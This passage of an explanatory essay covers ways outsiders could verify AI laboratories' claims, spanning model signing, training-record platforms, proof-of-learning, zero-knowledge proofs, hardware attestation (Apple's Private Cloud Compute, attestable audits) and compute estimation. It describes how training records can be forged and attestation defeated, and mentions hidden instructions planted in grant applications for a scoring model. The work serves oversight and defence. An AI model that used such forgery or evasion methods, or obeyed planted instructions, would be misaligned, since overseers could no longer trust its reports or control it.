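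Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after revealing that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had audited it for a decade. Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, people with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that EY did not check with OCBC directly between 2016 and 2018. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee, an outside firm that supposedly held the money for Wirecard.

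Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* gives the prosecutors' account of how some of those documents were made. The trustee, Citadelle, received draft wording for letters confirming the balances. Its director copied the wording onto Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters to EY on 29 March 2016. The letters described three accounts containing between €30 million and more than €66 million each, but Citadelle did not hold these sums. EY acknowledged the letters the same day.

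The director had nearly exposed the fraud earlier that month with a statement that did not fit Wirecard's story, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard's managers hurried to find an explanation, and he then confirmed to EY that he held the cash.

The letters came from an outside party, and a digital signature on them would have passed verification. EY could even have put a nonce in its request for Citadelle to return. But Citadelle was vouching for figures it had no records to support, much like the auditor who signs a compute total after checking the laboratory's spreadsheet. OCBC could have looked up the accounts in its own books.

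EY has pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws in its defence. Even if the law prevented OCBC from answering, EY still had no confirmation from the bank, and a letter from the trustee could not replace one. A report for the German parliament also criticised the 2018 audit. It found that EY seemed to have validated revenue from Wirecard's Asian partners "only indirectly", through confirmations from those partners and the trustee, and that inconsistencies in the documents could have alerted it to problems, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

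The auditors of Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, sent a request for confirmation. Fortune (2020) reports that, for one account, Parmalat gave them an address that belonged to one of its lawyers. The auditors should have got the bank's address from a source other than Parmalat, just as the hospital has to get Sigstore's root keys from a source other than the bundle.

Even a request sent to the right party can confirm only what that party knows. OCBC could have told EY what was in Wirecard's accounts at OCBC, but not what Wirecard owed to other banks.

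## Signing model weights and recording how they were trained

Most of the hospital's checks so far have been on model-server, the program that loads the laboratory's model. The weights are harder to check because they fill several very large files, nobody can read them like source code, and few outsiders could reproduce them.

### One signature for many files

A published model usually includes several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If the laboratory signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends one signed list of all the files.

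OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for such lists from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe what the signature covers, and CoSAI explains how to produce one:

1. Compute the digest of every file. For extremely large models, the signer can hash portions of a file separately so that several processors share the work.
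2. Write the digests into a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always give the same manifest. A root digest computed from the list can then identify the whole model in other documents.
3. Sign the manifest and save the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

For the laboratory's model, the manifest might look like this:

```
weights-1.safetensors    sha256 41ab...
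weights-2.safetensors    sha256 c07e...
config.json              sha256 5d92...
tokenizer.json           sha256 e813...
root digest              sha256 a6f0...
```

The laboratory's attestation can use the root digest wherever it needs $H(w)$.

To verify the model, the hospital checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with those in the manifest. If the laboratory offers the weights in several formats, the hospital needs to hash only the files it will use. It should reject any file not listed in the manifest, because some model formats can run code when loaded.

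OMS accepts company certificates, plain keys and Sigstore's short-lived certificates, but the hospital always has to specify which signer it expects. IBM's published command for checking its Granite models names both an IBM email address and IBM's own sign-in service. It has to name the service because a different one might accept the same address without checking it.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from the model catalogue's own server shortly before using it. An attacker who controlled that server could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so the hospital should get the certificate by another route, as it does with Sigstore's root keys.

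### Who signs, and when

NVIDIA says it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. The site signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account, so authors do nothing extra. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says Kaggle has integrated OMS but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so it is unclear how many Kaggle models are signed.

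*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 (0.21%) of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The count predates OMS, and a signed commit covers a change to a repository rather than a finished model.

The signer may not be the party that trained the model. For example, NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a catalogue page for Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. NVIDIA's signature shows which files NVIDIA published, but a user who wants to know whether those files match Meta's needs a digest or signature from Meta.

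In the Kaggle arrangement, the site also runs the sign-in service that verifies its users' identities. An intruder who controlled the site could therefore sign a model in any user's name, though the real user could find the signature's entry in Sigstore's log.

NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. If an employee altered the weights between training and signing, NVIDIA would sign the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as possible after training and again at publication, so that a comparison would reveal the change. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests building signing into training software, so that the command that saves a model also signs it.

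CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its properties, such as a test score. A basic OMS signature covers only integrity. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still described details of the training data and hardware as a planned addition.

An attestation with a valid signature can still contain a false test score, although CoSAI writes that consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation" if the signature is valid. The paper proposes that consumers respond to a false claim by trusting that signer less in future, but they first have to discover that the claim was false.

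### Listing the ingredients

Publishers usually describe a model's history in a model card, a page of documentation they write themselves. Many cards omit the training data. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the data, software, settings and earlier models used to build a new model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two existing formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI, but *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) reports that few developers use them. A structured list can be as unreliable as a model card. For example, ALOHA, a tool described in the paper, compiles AIBOMs from what uploaders have written on Hugging Face, so it repeats their mistakes.

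Tan and colleagues propose two groups of signed claims. Training claims describe how the laboratory produced the model, and release claims describe what a user needs to know before running it.

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, their versions and how the training run sampled them | Name, version and digest, with the signer if there is one |
| Training scripts, configuration and commits | File formats, excluding those that can run code on loading |
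| Software libraries and the system image | Whether the model comes with custom code |
| Learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar settings | Results of scans for malware and unsafe files |
| Type of accelerator chip and driver versions | Summary of basic tests and security checks |
| Start and end times, with digests of the logs and outputs | Network, file and hardware access that the model needs |

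The hospital can check many of the release claims by inspecting the files and running its own scans, but it can't check the training claims this way because a different training history could have produced the same weights.

Tan and colleagues propose recording some training settings, such as driver versions, only as hashes. Driver versions are as easy to guess as a compute total, so these hashes would also need to include a random value.

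The position paper reports no experimental results. In its worked example, the gate quarantines a model that has no signer and is in an unsafe format. The tests that Tan and colleagues plan do not cover the case of a laboratory signing a false account of its own training.

### A platform that observes the training

AIBoMGen takes the record-keeping away from the developer. It is an experimental training service whose operator runs the training, observes it and signs the record:

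1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings. The service does not accept the developer's own code.
2. A worker machine runs a fixed training program in an isolated container. It records the settings, the software environment and the resources used.
3. The worker computes digests of the inputs and outputs and puts them in a signed in-toto record.
4. The worker creates and signs an AIBOM in CycloneDX format, then saves everything in storage that only the platform can write to.

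Creating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, while training took between 13 and 231 seconds. This added about 3% to the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% to the longest. All the tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card. The timing test varied the number of passes through the data, not the size of the files, so the result does not apply to weights of several hundred gigabytes. Hashing those would take much longer, but still very little time compared with months of training.

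If someone other than the laboratory runs the platform, the platform's record is third-party evidence based on its own observations. A relying party must then trust the operator, its software, the isolation of its containers and the sign-in service that controls access. It must also trust that nobody has stolen the platform's signing key. A single key pair signs every customer's records, so a thief could forge a history for any model.

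Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping the key in secure hardware and replacing it regularly. They also suggest that each customer could eventually have its own key, which would limit the damage if one were stolen. But a laboratory that held the key to its own records could sign anything, so the operator would still need to sign each record itself. A public log would make conflicting records visible, and the researchers list Sigstore and its log as future work.

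An accurate record can still be misleading. The platform hashes a dataset but doesn't evaluate its contents, so it accepts harmful data in the right format. A developer could also do nearly all the training elsewhere, upload the partly trained model as the starting point, and do only the last part on the platform. The AIBOM would contain the correct digest of the starting model, but a careless reader might mistake the record for the model's whole training history.

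AIBoMGen supports only certain classification and prediction tasks in one programming framework, TensorFlow. Laboratories that train large language models normally use their own code, which the platform excludes because it could interfere with the record. Processors that can sign a statement of what they are running may eventually loosen this restriction.

### Why a large model is hard to rebuild

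For model-server, an independent rebuild could replace trust in the build platform, but this rarely works for large models. If the original training took months on a large cluster, an outsider would need a similar cluster for a similar time. The outsider would also need all the training data, which laboratories often keep secret.

Even with the data and a cluster, the outsider would probably get different weights. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of handling fractions, so the order of a calculation can change its answer. With 32-bit numbers,

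$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

In the first sum, the computer cannot store 100,000,001, so it rounds it back to 100,000,000. Training splits large sums among thousands of processing units and can combine their results in a different order each run. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny rounding differences accumulate. Two runs performed honestly can end with different numbers throughout, so no list of harmless file differences would cover them.

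Researchers have found ways to make training more repeatable. However, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), approaches that repeat the training either expose private data and weights or require as much computing power as the original run.

### Re-running a sample

An option that takes less computation is to save the weights at intervals during training and repeat only some of the segments in between. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this as a way for a model's owner to show that it had done the work of training. The record includes the dataset, the saved weights $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_n$, and a list of the data the run used between each save and the next.

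To check segment $i$, a verifier loads $W_{i-1}$, trains on the listed data and gets $W'_i$. Rounding means that $W'_i$ will rarely equal $W_i$ exactly, so the verifier accepts a small difference. A later scheme, proof-of-training-data, compares the difference with how far the weights moved during the segment. In simplified form, the segment passes if

$$\frac{\lVert W'_i - W_i \rVert}{\lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert} < \epsilon,$$

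where $\epsilon$ is a limit chosen to allow for hardware differences.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20 chosen at random, which takes about 2% of the original computation. If 100 segments are false, the verifier has about an 88% chance of picking at least one, since $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. If only one is false, the chance is 2%. A forger therefore does best to falsify only one segment. The original scheme is meant to prevent this by checking the largest changes in the weights first.

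Researchers soon found ways around proof-of-learning. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes an attack by someone who already has the final weights and the data. The attacker trains honestly for a few steps, then constructs altered training examples that move the model to the final weights in one more step. A verifier who repeats that step with the altered examples gets close enough to the claimed weights to accept the proof. The attack takes much less work than honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported that its attacks usually had smaller reproduction errors and used fewer resources than the baselines.

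These attacks were meant to help a thief claim someone else's model, but a laboratory could also use them to understate how much computing power it used. The laboratory already has the final weights and the data. If it can forge a record of reaching those weights with less computation, it can present that record as the whole training run. The forged record could also leave out data the laboratory should not have used. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that two accepted records for the same model could then differ on whether it had trained on a particular example.

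*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which proposed proof-of-training-data, combines occasional re-runs of training segments with checks that need little enough computation to apply to every segment. One check looks for abrupt jumps in the model's error on test data. Another plots how far the weights moved in each segment. The paper claims that its methods together address every attack published by 2023, but this is the designers' own assessment and doesn't cover later attacks.

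Logging the digest of each checkpoint during training would make forgery harder, because the attack requires the final weights, which would not exist yet. But the laboratory could finish training in secret first, then log a forged run as if it were happening live. The verifier also needs access to the weights and the training data, so this method suits an auditor working inside the laboratory better than an outsider.

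### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The laboratory first publishes a commitment to its data, which fixes the data but keeps it hidden, much like a digest of the data with a random value added. It then proves that it knows a dataset $D$ for which

$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(D) \quad\text{and}\quad w = \mathrm{Train}(w_0, D),$$

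where $c$ is the published commitment, $w_0$ the starting weights and $w$ the finished ones. A stranger can verify the proof without seeing the data.

A training step consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The laboratory represents each matrix as a polynomial over a finite set of about $2^{254}$ numbers, and the verifier checks the claimed product at a random point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing. Some operations, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, are hard to express as multiplication and addition. For those, the laboratory proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

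These systems replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers of fixed precision, so each calculation has only one correct answer. A forger can no longer exploit the small numerical differences that must be tolerated when checking by re-running. But the laboratory has to either train with that arithmetic or accept that the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one it ran.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that folds the proofs of many training steps into one short proof. An outsider could then check a long training run quickly, but the laboratory would still have to prove every step.

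That work takes a great deal of computation. Liang and colleagues cite a time of 882 seconds for a system called Kaizen to handle one training step of an image network with 10.1 million parameters. Another system, zkDL, is faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL takes less than a second per update for a network of similar size, though the survey puts the time in the tens of seconds.

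*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handled much larger models by proving only fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. For one of the largest models, which had 13 billion parameters, one training step on one example took 249 seconds to prove on a single data-centre GPU, plus 554 seconds for the commitments. Verification took less than four seconds.

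At that rate, 10,000 such steps would take the GPU about 93 days. Reusing some of the commitments might shorten this, but larger batches would lengthen it. Training a model from scratch changes all the weights and uses far more examples.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar kind of fine-tuning. These figures need independent confirmation because the paper includes long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, describes proofs of training as prototypes and says training is much harder to prove than a model's answer to a query.

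To avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained, Liang and colleagues designed a protocol for proving its test score instead. The laboratory commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to them. It then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Although the paper's title includes the phrase "proof of training", the protocol does not prove how the laboratory produced the weights.

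Liang and colleagues give a figure of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters on a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). They added up estimates for separate operations, based partly on measurements with synthetic numbers, so this is not the time for a complete proof. At their measured rate, committing to the weights would take about another half hour, but the laboratory would have to do that only once per model.

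| Work | What it proves | Largest model | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues (2025) | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | A finished model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | Estimated 131 seconds, plus about half an hour for a reusable commitment |

### What a stranger could confirm

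The table shows what each method would let an outsider confirm about the three claims in the laboratory's signed file.

| Method | Code and data | Computing power | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OMS signature** | Only that the signed files are unchanged | Nothing | Whether a tester's report is about these files, if it gives their digest |
| **Record from an outside training platform** | Which inputs the platform used, if the platform is trustworthy | What the platform measured during its part of the training | Nothing, unless the platform also ran the tests |
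| **Re-running segments** | That the sampled segments are plausible, if an auditor has the data | A rough check on the run described, unless the laboratory forged it | Nothing |
| **Zero-knowledge proof of training** | That the committed data and stated procedure give these weights | The size of the calculation that the proof covers | Nothing |
| **Zero-knowledge proof of a score** | Nothing | Nothing | The score on tests that the auditor chose |

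Outsiders cannot yet confirm the first two claims for a large model trained from scratch on the laboratory's own cluster. The outside platform does not support such a run, re-running segments of the training requires secret data, and proofs of training require too much computation. Statistical tests may show that the weights were derived from another published model, but they don't show the full training data or how much computing power was used.

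The hospital can do more to check the third claim because it has the weights. If the safety tests are public, it can run them and compare the scores without a zero-knowledge proof. Matching scores would show that the model performs as the laboratory said, though not that the laboratory ran the tests before release. If the laboratory had kept the weights secret, Liang and colleagues' protocol would be more useful.

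Proofs that required less computation would still not fully establish the total compute used. For a model supposedly trained from scratch, the starting weights $w_0$ would have to be random numbers that anyone could generate from a published seed. Otherwise, the laboratory could start the proof from a nearly finished model. Even with the right starting point, the proof would cover only the run that produced the final weights, not any failed attempts before it.

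## Statements signed by hardware

A laboratory that trains a model on its own cluster has no outside platform to sign a record of the run. As a partial substitute, some processors can sign a statement of what code they are running, using a key that their owner is not supposed to be able to read. The code runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor, which encrypts the area's memory so that the machine's administrators can't read it. Early TEEs held one small application, but newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, hold a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 has a similar mode for AI work.

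### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the laboratory hosts a copy of model-server, and the hospital wants to send it questions about patients. The hospital first wants to know that this copy doesn't store them. Remote attestation lets it check the software on a machine it cannot visit. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the parts of the process, which fit together like this:

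1. The chip maker puts a unique secret key in each chip and certifies the keys that the chip will use for signing.
2. As the server starts, the chip computes a digest of each piece of software before running it, and combines the digests into one value called the measurement.
3. Software inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
4. The hospital sends a random number. The chip signs the number, the measurement and the new public key together.
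5. The hospital checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's root certificate and that the number is the one it sent. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, the published measurement of the software it expects.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its questions with the public key.

Write $c_i$ for the $i$-th piece of software and $m_0$ for a fixed starting value. The chip computes

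$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\Vert\, H(c_i)).$$

Software that loads later can add to the measurement but cannot return it to an earlier value, so a malicious program cannot erase the record that it was loaded.

Without the public key in step 4, the laboratory could forward the random number to an honest server, pass on that server's signed reply, and then read the hospital's questions on a different machine.

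The signed report also gives the version of the chip's firmware, its built-in software. The hospital needs current information to judge whether that version is safe, because a version considered safe last month may have a known flaw today.

### What a measurement refers to

A matching measurement shows that the server started with the expected software. The measurement is only a digest, so somebody has to read the source code to learn what the software does, and then show that this source produces the software with that measurement. A reproducible build is one way to show it. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, compiling the program inside a TEE, which ties the finished file to a particular snapshot of the source. The hospital then also needs a reference value for the build environment, but one inspected environment can serve many programs.

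The measurement must also cover every setting that matters. For example, Model-server might have an option to save all prompts. If the laboratory could switch it on without changing the measurement, the hospital would see the option in the source code but could not tell whether it was in use. Trail of Bits heavily emphasized incomplete measurements in its audit report on WhatsApp's private AI service, according to Gloria Z. She also warns that the measurement describes the software at launch, so an attacker who breaks into the running system later can change the software without changing the measurement.

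### Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical overview of the service, promises that nobody except the user can read a request, including Apple's own staff. The user's device helps to enforce this:

1. Apple adds the measurements of every PCC software release to a public transparency log.
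2. The device asks for a server and receives a short list of those likely to be free.
3. It checks each server's certificate and compares the server's signed measurements with the log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can open it.

A server running unlogged software therefore cannot decrypt any data it receives. This prevents Apple from secretly routing one person's requests to a special version of the software, much as a browser that requires proof of logging rejects a rogue certificate that has not been logged.

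Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related device updates come out. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download a release, check the log's consistency, and run the release on a Mac. But Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to study the rest in compiled form, which is much slower. A harmful release could run for weeks before researchers could inspect it, although its log entry would remain as evidence.

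In the original system, Apple designed the chips, certified their keys, wrote the software and made the devices that checked it, so the attestations were self-issued. Users got outside assurance from researchers who could inspect the published software, not from the signature.

Tinfoil, a smaller company that hosts AI models privately, does not make processors, so its attestations trace back to an outside chip maker. Its measurement covers a configuration file and a small program that runs first. Gloria Z explains that this program enforces the file's settings, collects separate attestations from attached devices such as AI chips, and adds the results to the report that the main processor signs. This addresses the problem of unmeasured settings and extends the check to the chips that do most of the computation.

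Most users of large AI services cannot make such a check. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI models in use, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested answers through its API, although both companies rent out machines with TEEs.

### Testing a model without seeing it

A TEE can also help with the third claim in the laboratory's signed file, that the model went through safety testing. An outside tester would like to run its own tests, but the laboratory may refuse to hand over the weights. The tester may also want to keep its questions secret, since the laboratory could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let both sides keep their secrets:

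1. A TEE starts from a public software image and attests to that image and to a new public key.
2. The laboratory and the tester each check the attestation. The laboratory then sends the weights, and the tester sends the test program and questions, all encrypted for the TEE.
3. The TEE runs the test in an isolated area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the record.
4. It signs a statement containing the digests of the model, the test program and the questions, along with the overall score. The statement goes into a transparency log.

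When a user later queries the model, a second TEE checks that the loaded weights match the audited digest and stops if they don't. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the prompt and the audit score. The laboratory therefore cannot present a genuine test report for one version as a report about another.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These run on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran three tests of 500 prompts each and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on a GPU without a TEE.

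| | Compressed model in the TEE | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The TEE run was about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive than the GPU run. At that speed, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours. The paper's results show that an ordinary processor without a TEE cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, although the introduction gives this figure for the TEE. The TEE was only about 10% slower than the same number of processor cores outside it, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Nearly all the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with TEEs to reduce the total overhead to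 as little as five times, but had not tested this.

Compression causes a subtler problem, because the protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the full one but lets the laboratory serve the full model to users while citing the compressed model's score. Schnabl and colleagues call the audit of the compressed model a valid approximation. In their results, however, the two models' accuracy differs by 7.5 percentage points, so a relying party should ask for a test of the version it will use.

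The method takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires trusting a hardware company instead of relying on mathematics. Each new kind of audit has also needed its own protocol, according to *Cove*, a later project meant to build audits from reusable parts.

### A record that outsiders can recheck

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a stored record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. A rejected applicant may still want proof that the agency used the approved model and rules on the application as submitted.

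Before the evaluations begin, the agency signs a list of digests for the approved model, rules, prompt and software, and puts the list in a transparency log. For each application, the TEE produces a signed bundle with the digests of the original file and of the cleaned-up text given to the model, the measurement, the model's output and a timestamp. An appeals board can later make five checks:

1. The attestation leads back to the chip maker's root certificate.
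2. The measurement matches the approved list.
3. The output matches its digest, so nobody edited the score afterwards.
4. The digest of the original file matches the application that the agency received.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted service and predates the dispute.

The board can make all five checks without seeing the model or trusting the agency's computers. But the agency removes hidden instructions to the model from the application outside the TEE, and the checks do not show that it left the rest of the application intact. To check that, the board would have to get the original file, preferably from the applicant, repeat the cleaning, and compare digests.

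A bundle cannot show whether the agency produced others. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an agency could run an evaluation several times and keep the score it preferred, unless the TEE's software prevented repeats. Bicakci says that attestation does not show that a score is fair, since a badly designed rule would pass if applied consistently. He also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own list of approved digests, and would prefer an independent body to keep it. He has not reported building or measuring the proposed design.

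### Who holds the machine

The relying party has to trust the chip maker's design and its handling of keys, because anyone who could certify a false key could produce valid reports without owning a chip. The machine is often in a building owned by the laboratory or by a company the laboratory pays.

TEE makers originally focused on software attacks, including those by administrators with full control of the operating system. Gloria Z notes that data centres relied on cameras and locked cages to deter physical attacks. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine the attestation of current processors. Cameras and cages offer little protection if the potential attacker owns the data centre.

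Apple's stated threat model for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server might defeat some of the hardware's protections. Apple photographs the components in high resolution at the factory before sealing each server and activating a tamper switch. Several teams inspect the server again at the data centre, with an observer from outside Apple, before it receives a certificate. Apple also tries to make a captured server less useful. Requests carry no user identity, an outside company's relay hides the sender's network address, and only a few servers can read each request. An attacker with one server would get a small, random share of requests and could not target a particular user.

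Spreading requests across servers protects users' privacy because a spy must compromise the particular server that handles the victim's request. It would not stop a laboratory from lying about its own work, because the laboratory could forge an attestation by defeating any one chip it owns that has a valid certificate.

Apple commissioned an outside examination of how PCC servers get their certificates. The accounting firm EY concludes in its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY did not examine physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers, or the integrity of Apple's AI services. EY intends the report for Apple, certain security researchers and business customers, and says no one else should rely on it.

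In June 2026, after the period that EY examined, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices accept, but Google holds the machines. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system and requires attestations that rest on at least two independent vendors for any component that an attacker could use to extract user data. A stolen key or a flaw at one vendor would then not be enough to defeat this check, though whoever holds the server has physical access to both vendors' chips. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the protections were incomplete at the announcement and that Apple planned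 to add the rest during the summer's test period.

These arrangements divide the roles in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who certifies the chip | Who has the machine | Whose conduct the statement describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PCC on Apple's servers** | Apple | Apple or a company that houses its servers | Apple |
| **PCC on Google's servers** | Outside vendors, including Google | Google | Apple |
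| **The Attestable Audits prototype** | Amazon | Amazon | The model's developer |
| **Training on a laboratory's own cluster** | The chip maker | The laboratory | The laboratory |

The laboratory's own cluster is the hardest case because the party under suspicion physically holds the machine. For a safety test, the laboratory and the tester can avoid this by using a data centre that neither controls. They can also repeat the test on hardware from several makers and let each relying party decide which result to believe, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that every additional system receives the secret weights and questions, so a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

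Moving a large training run is much less practical, so some researchers want to make the chips harder to tamper with. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks claims about the chip's use. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing keys. They want the design to be public so that rival states could inspect it, and the device to act as the trusted third party. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also treat protection against well-resourced attackers as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists attestation of AI workloads for regulators as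 needing research and development.

Even a tamper-proof chip would attest only to the software in its own TEE. The laboratory could run different software in a second virtual machine on the same server without changing the first one's attestation.

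## Reporting training compute

Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers have extra duties. The laboratory's signed file states this total. If the laboratory trained a large model on its own cluster, a regulator cannot yet confirm the total with a signature, a rebuild or a proof. The regulator can still check whether the total is plausible and compare it with records that other companies keep for their own reasons.

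### Two ways to estimate it

Developers usually calculate training compute rather than measure it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods, one based on the model and the other on the hardware.

To start from the model, count the work done for each token of training text. The model first makes a prediction (the forward pass) and then works out how to adjust its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. With $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

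$$C \approx 6PD.$$

Suppose the laboratory's model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Then

$$C \approx 6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

The 200 billion are the model's active parameters. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for any one token. If this model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number in the formula would make the compute estimate five times too high.

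The hardware method needs the number of chips $N$, the length of the run in seconds $L$, each chip's peak speed $H$, and the utilisation $U$, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. The laboratory used 20,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). Each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second at most and ran at 35% of that:

$$C = N L H U = 20{,}000 \times (2.592 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

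The two results agree, but the laboratory supplied every input. Utilisation would be the hardest input for an outsider to check. A supplier knows how many chips it delivered, and the chip maker publishes their peak speed, but only the laboratory knows how much of that speed its training program reached. With everything else unchanged, 30% utilisation gives $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations and 50% gives $2.6 \times 10^{25}$, so a laboratory that wanted a lower total could report a lower percentage.

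A worked example from the European Commission (2025) shows how much an assumed utilisation can distort a compute estimate. The developer of a one-billion-parameter language model reported 370,000 hours of chip time. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and calculated $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. For the $6PD$ formula to give the same answer, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest training set in the Commission's other examples. The chips probably ran well below 50% utilisation, or spent much of their time on something other than ordinary training steps.

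Even a perfect count of the chips' operations can differ from an honest declaration. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and compute them again. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The laboratory's chips would then execute $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, while the laboratory declared $1.8 \times 10^{25}$, because the Commission lets developers leave recomputation out. A regulator that obtained the higher count would have to determine whether the extra $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations were recomputation or an undeclared second run.

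### What counts towards the European total

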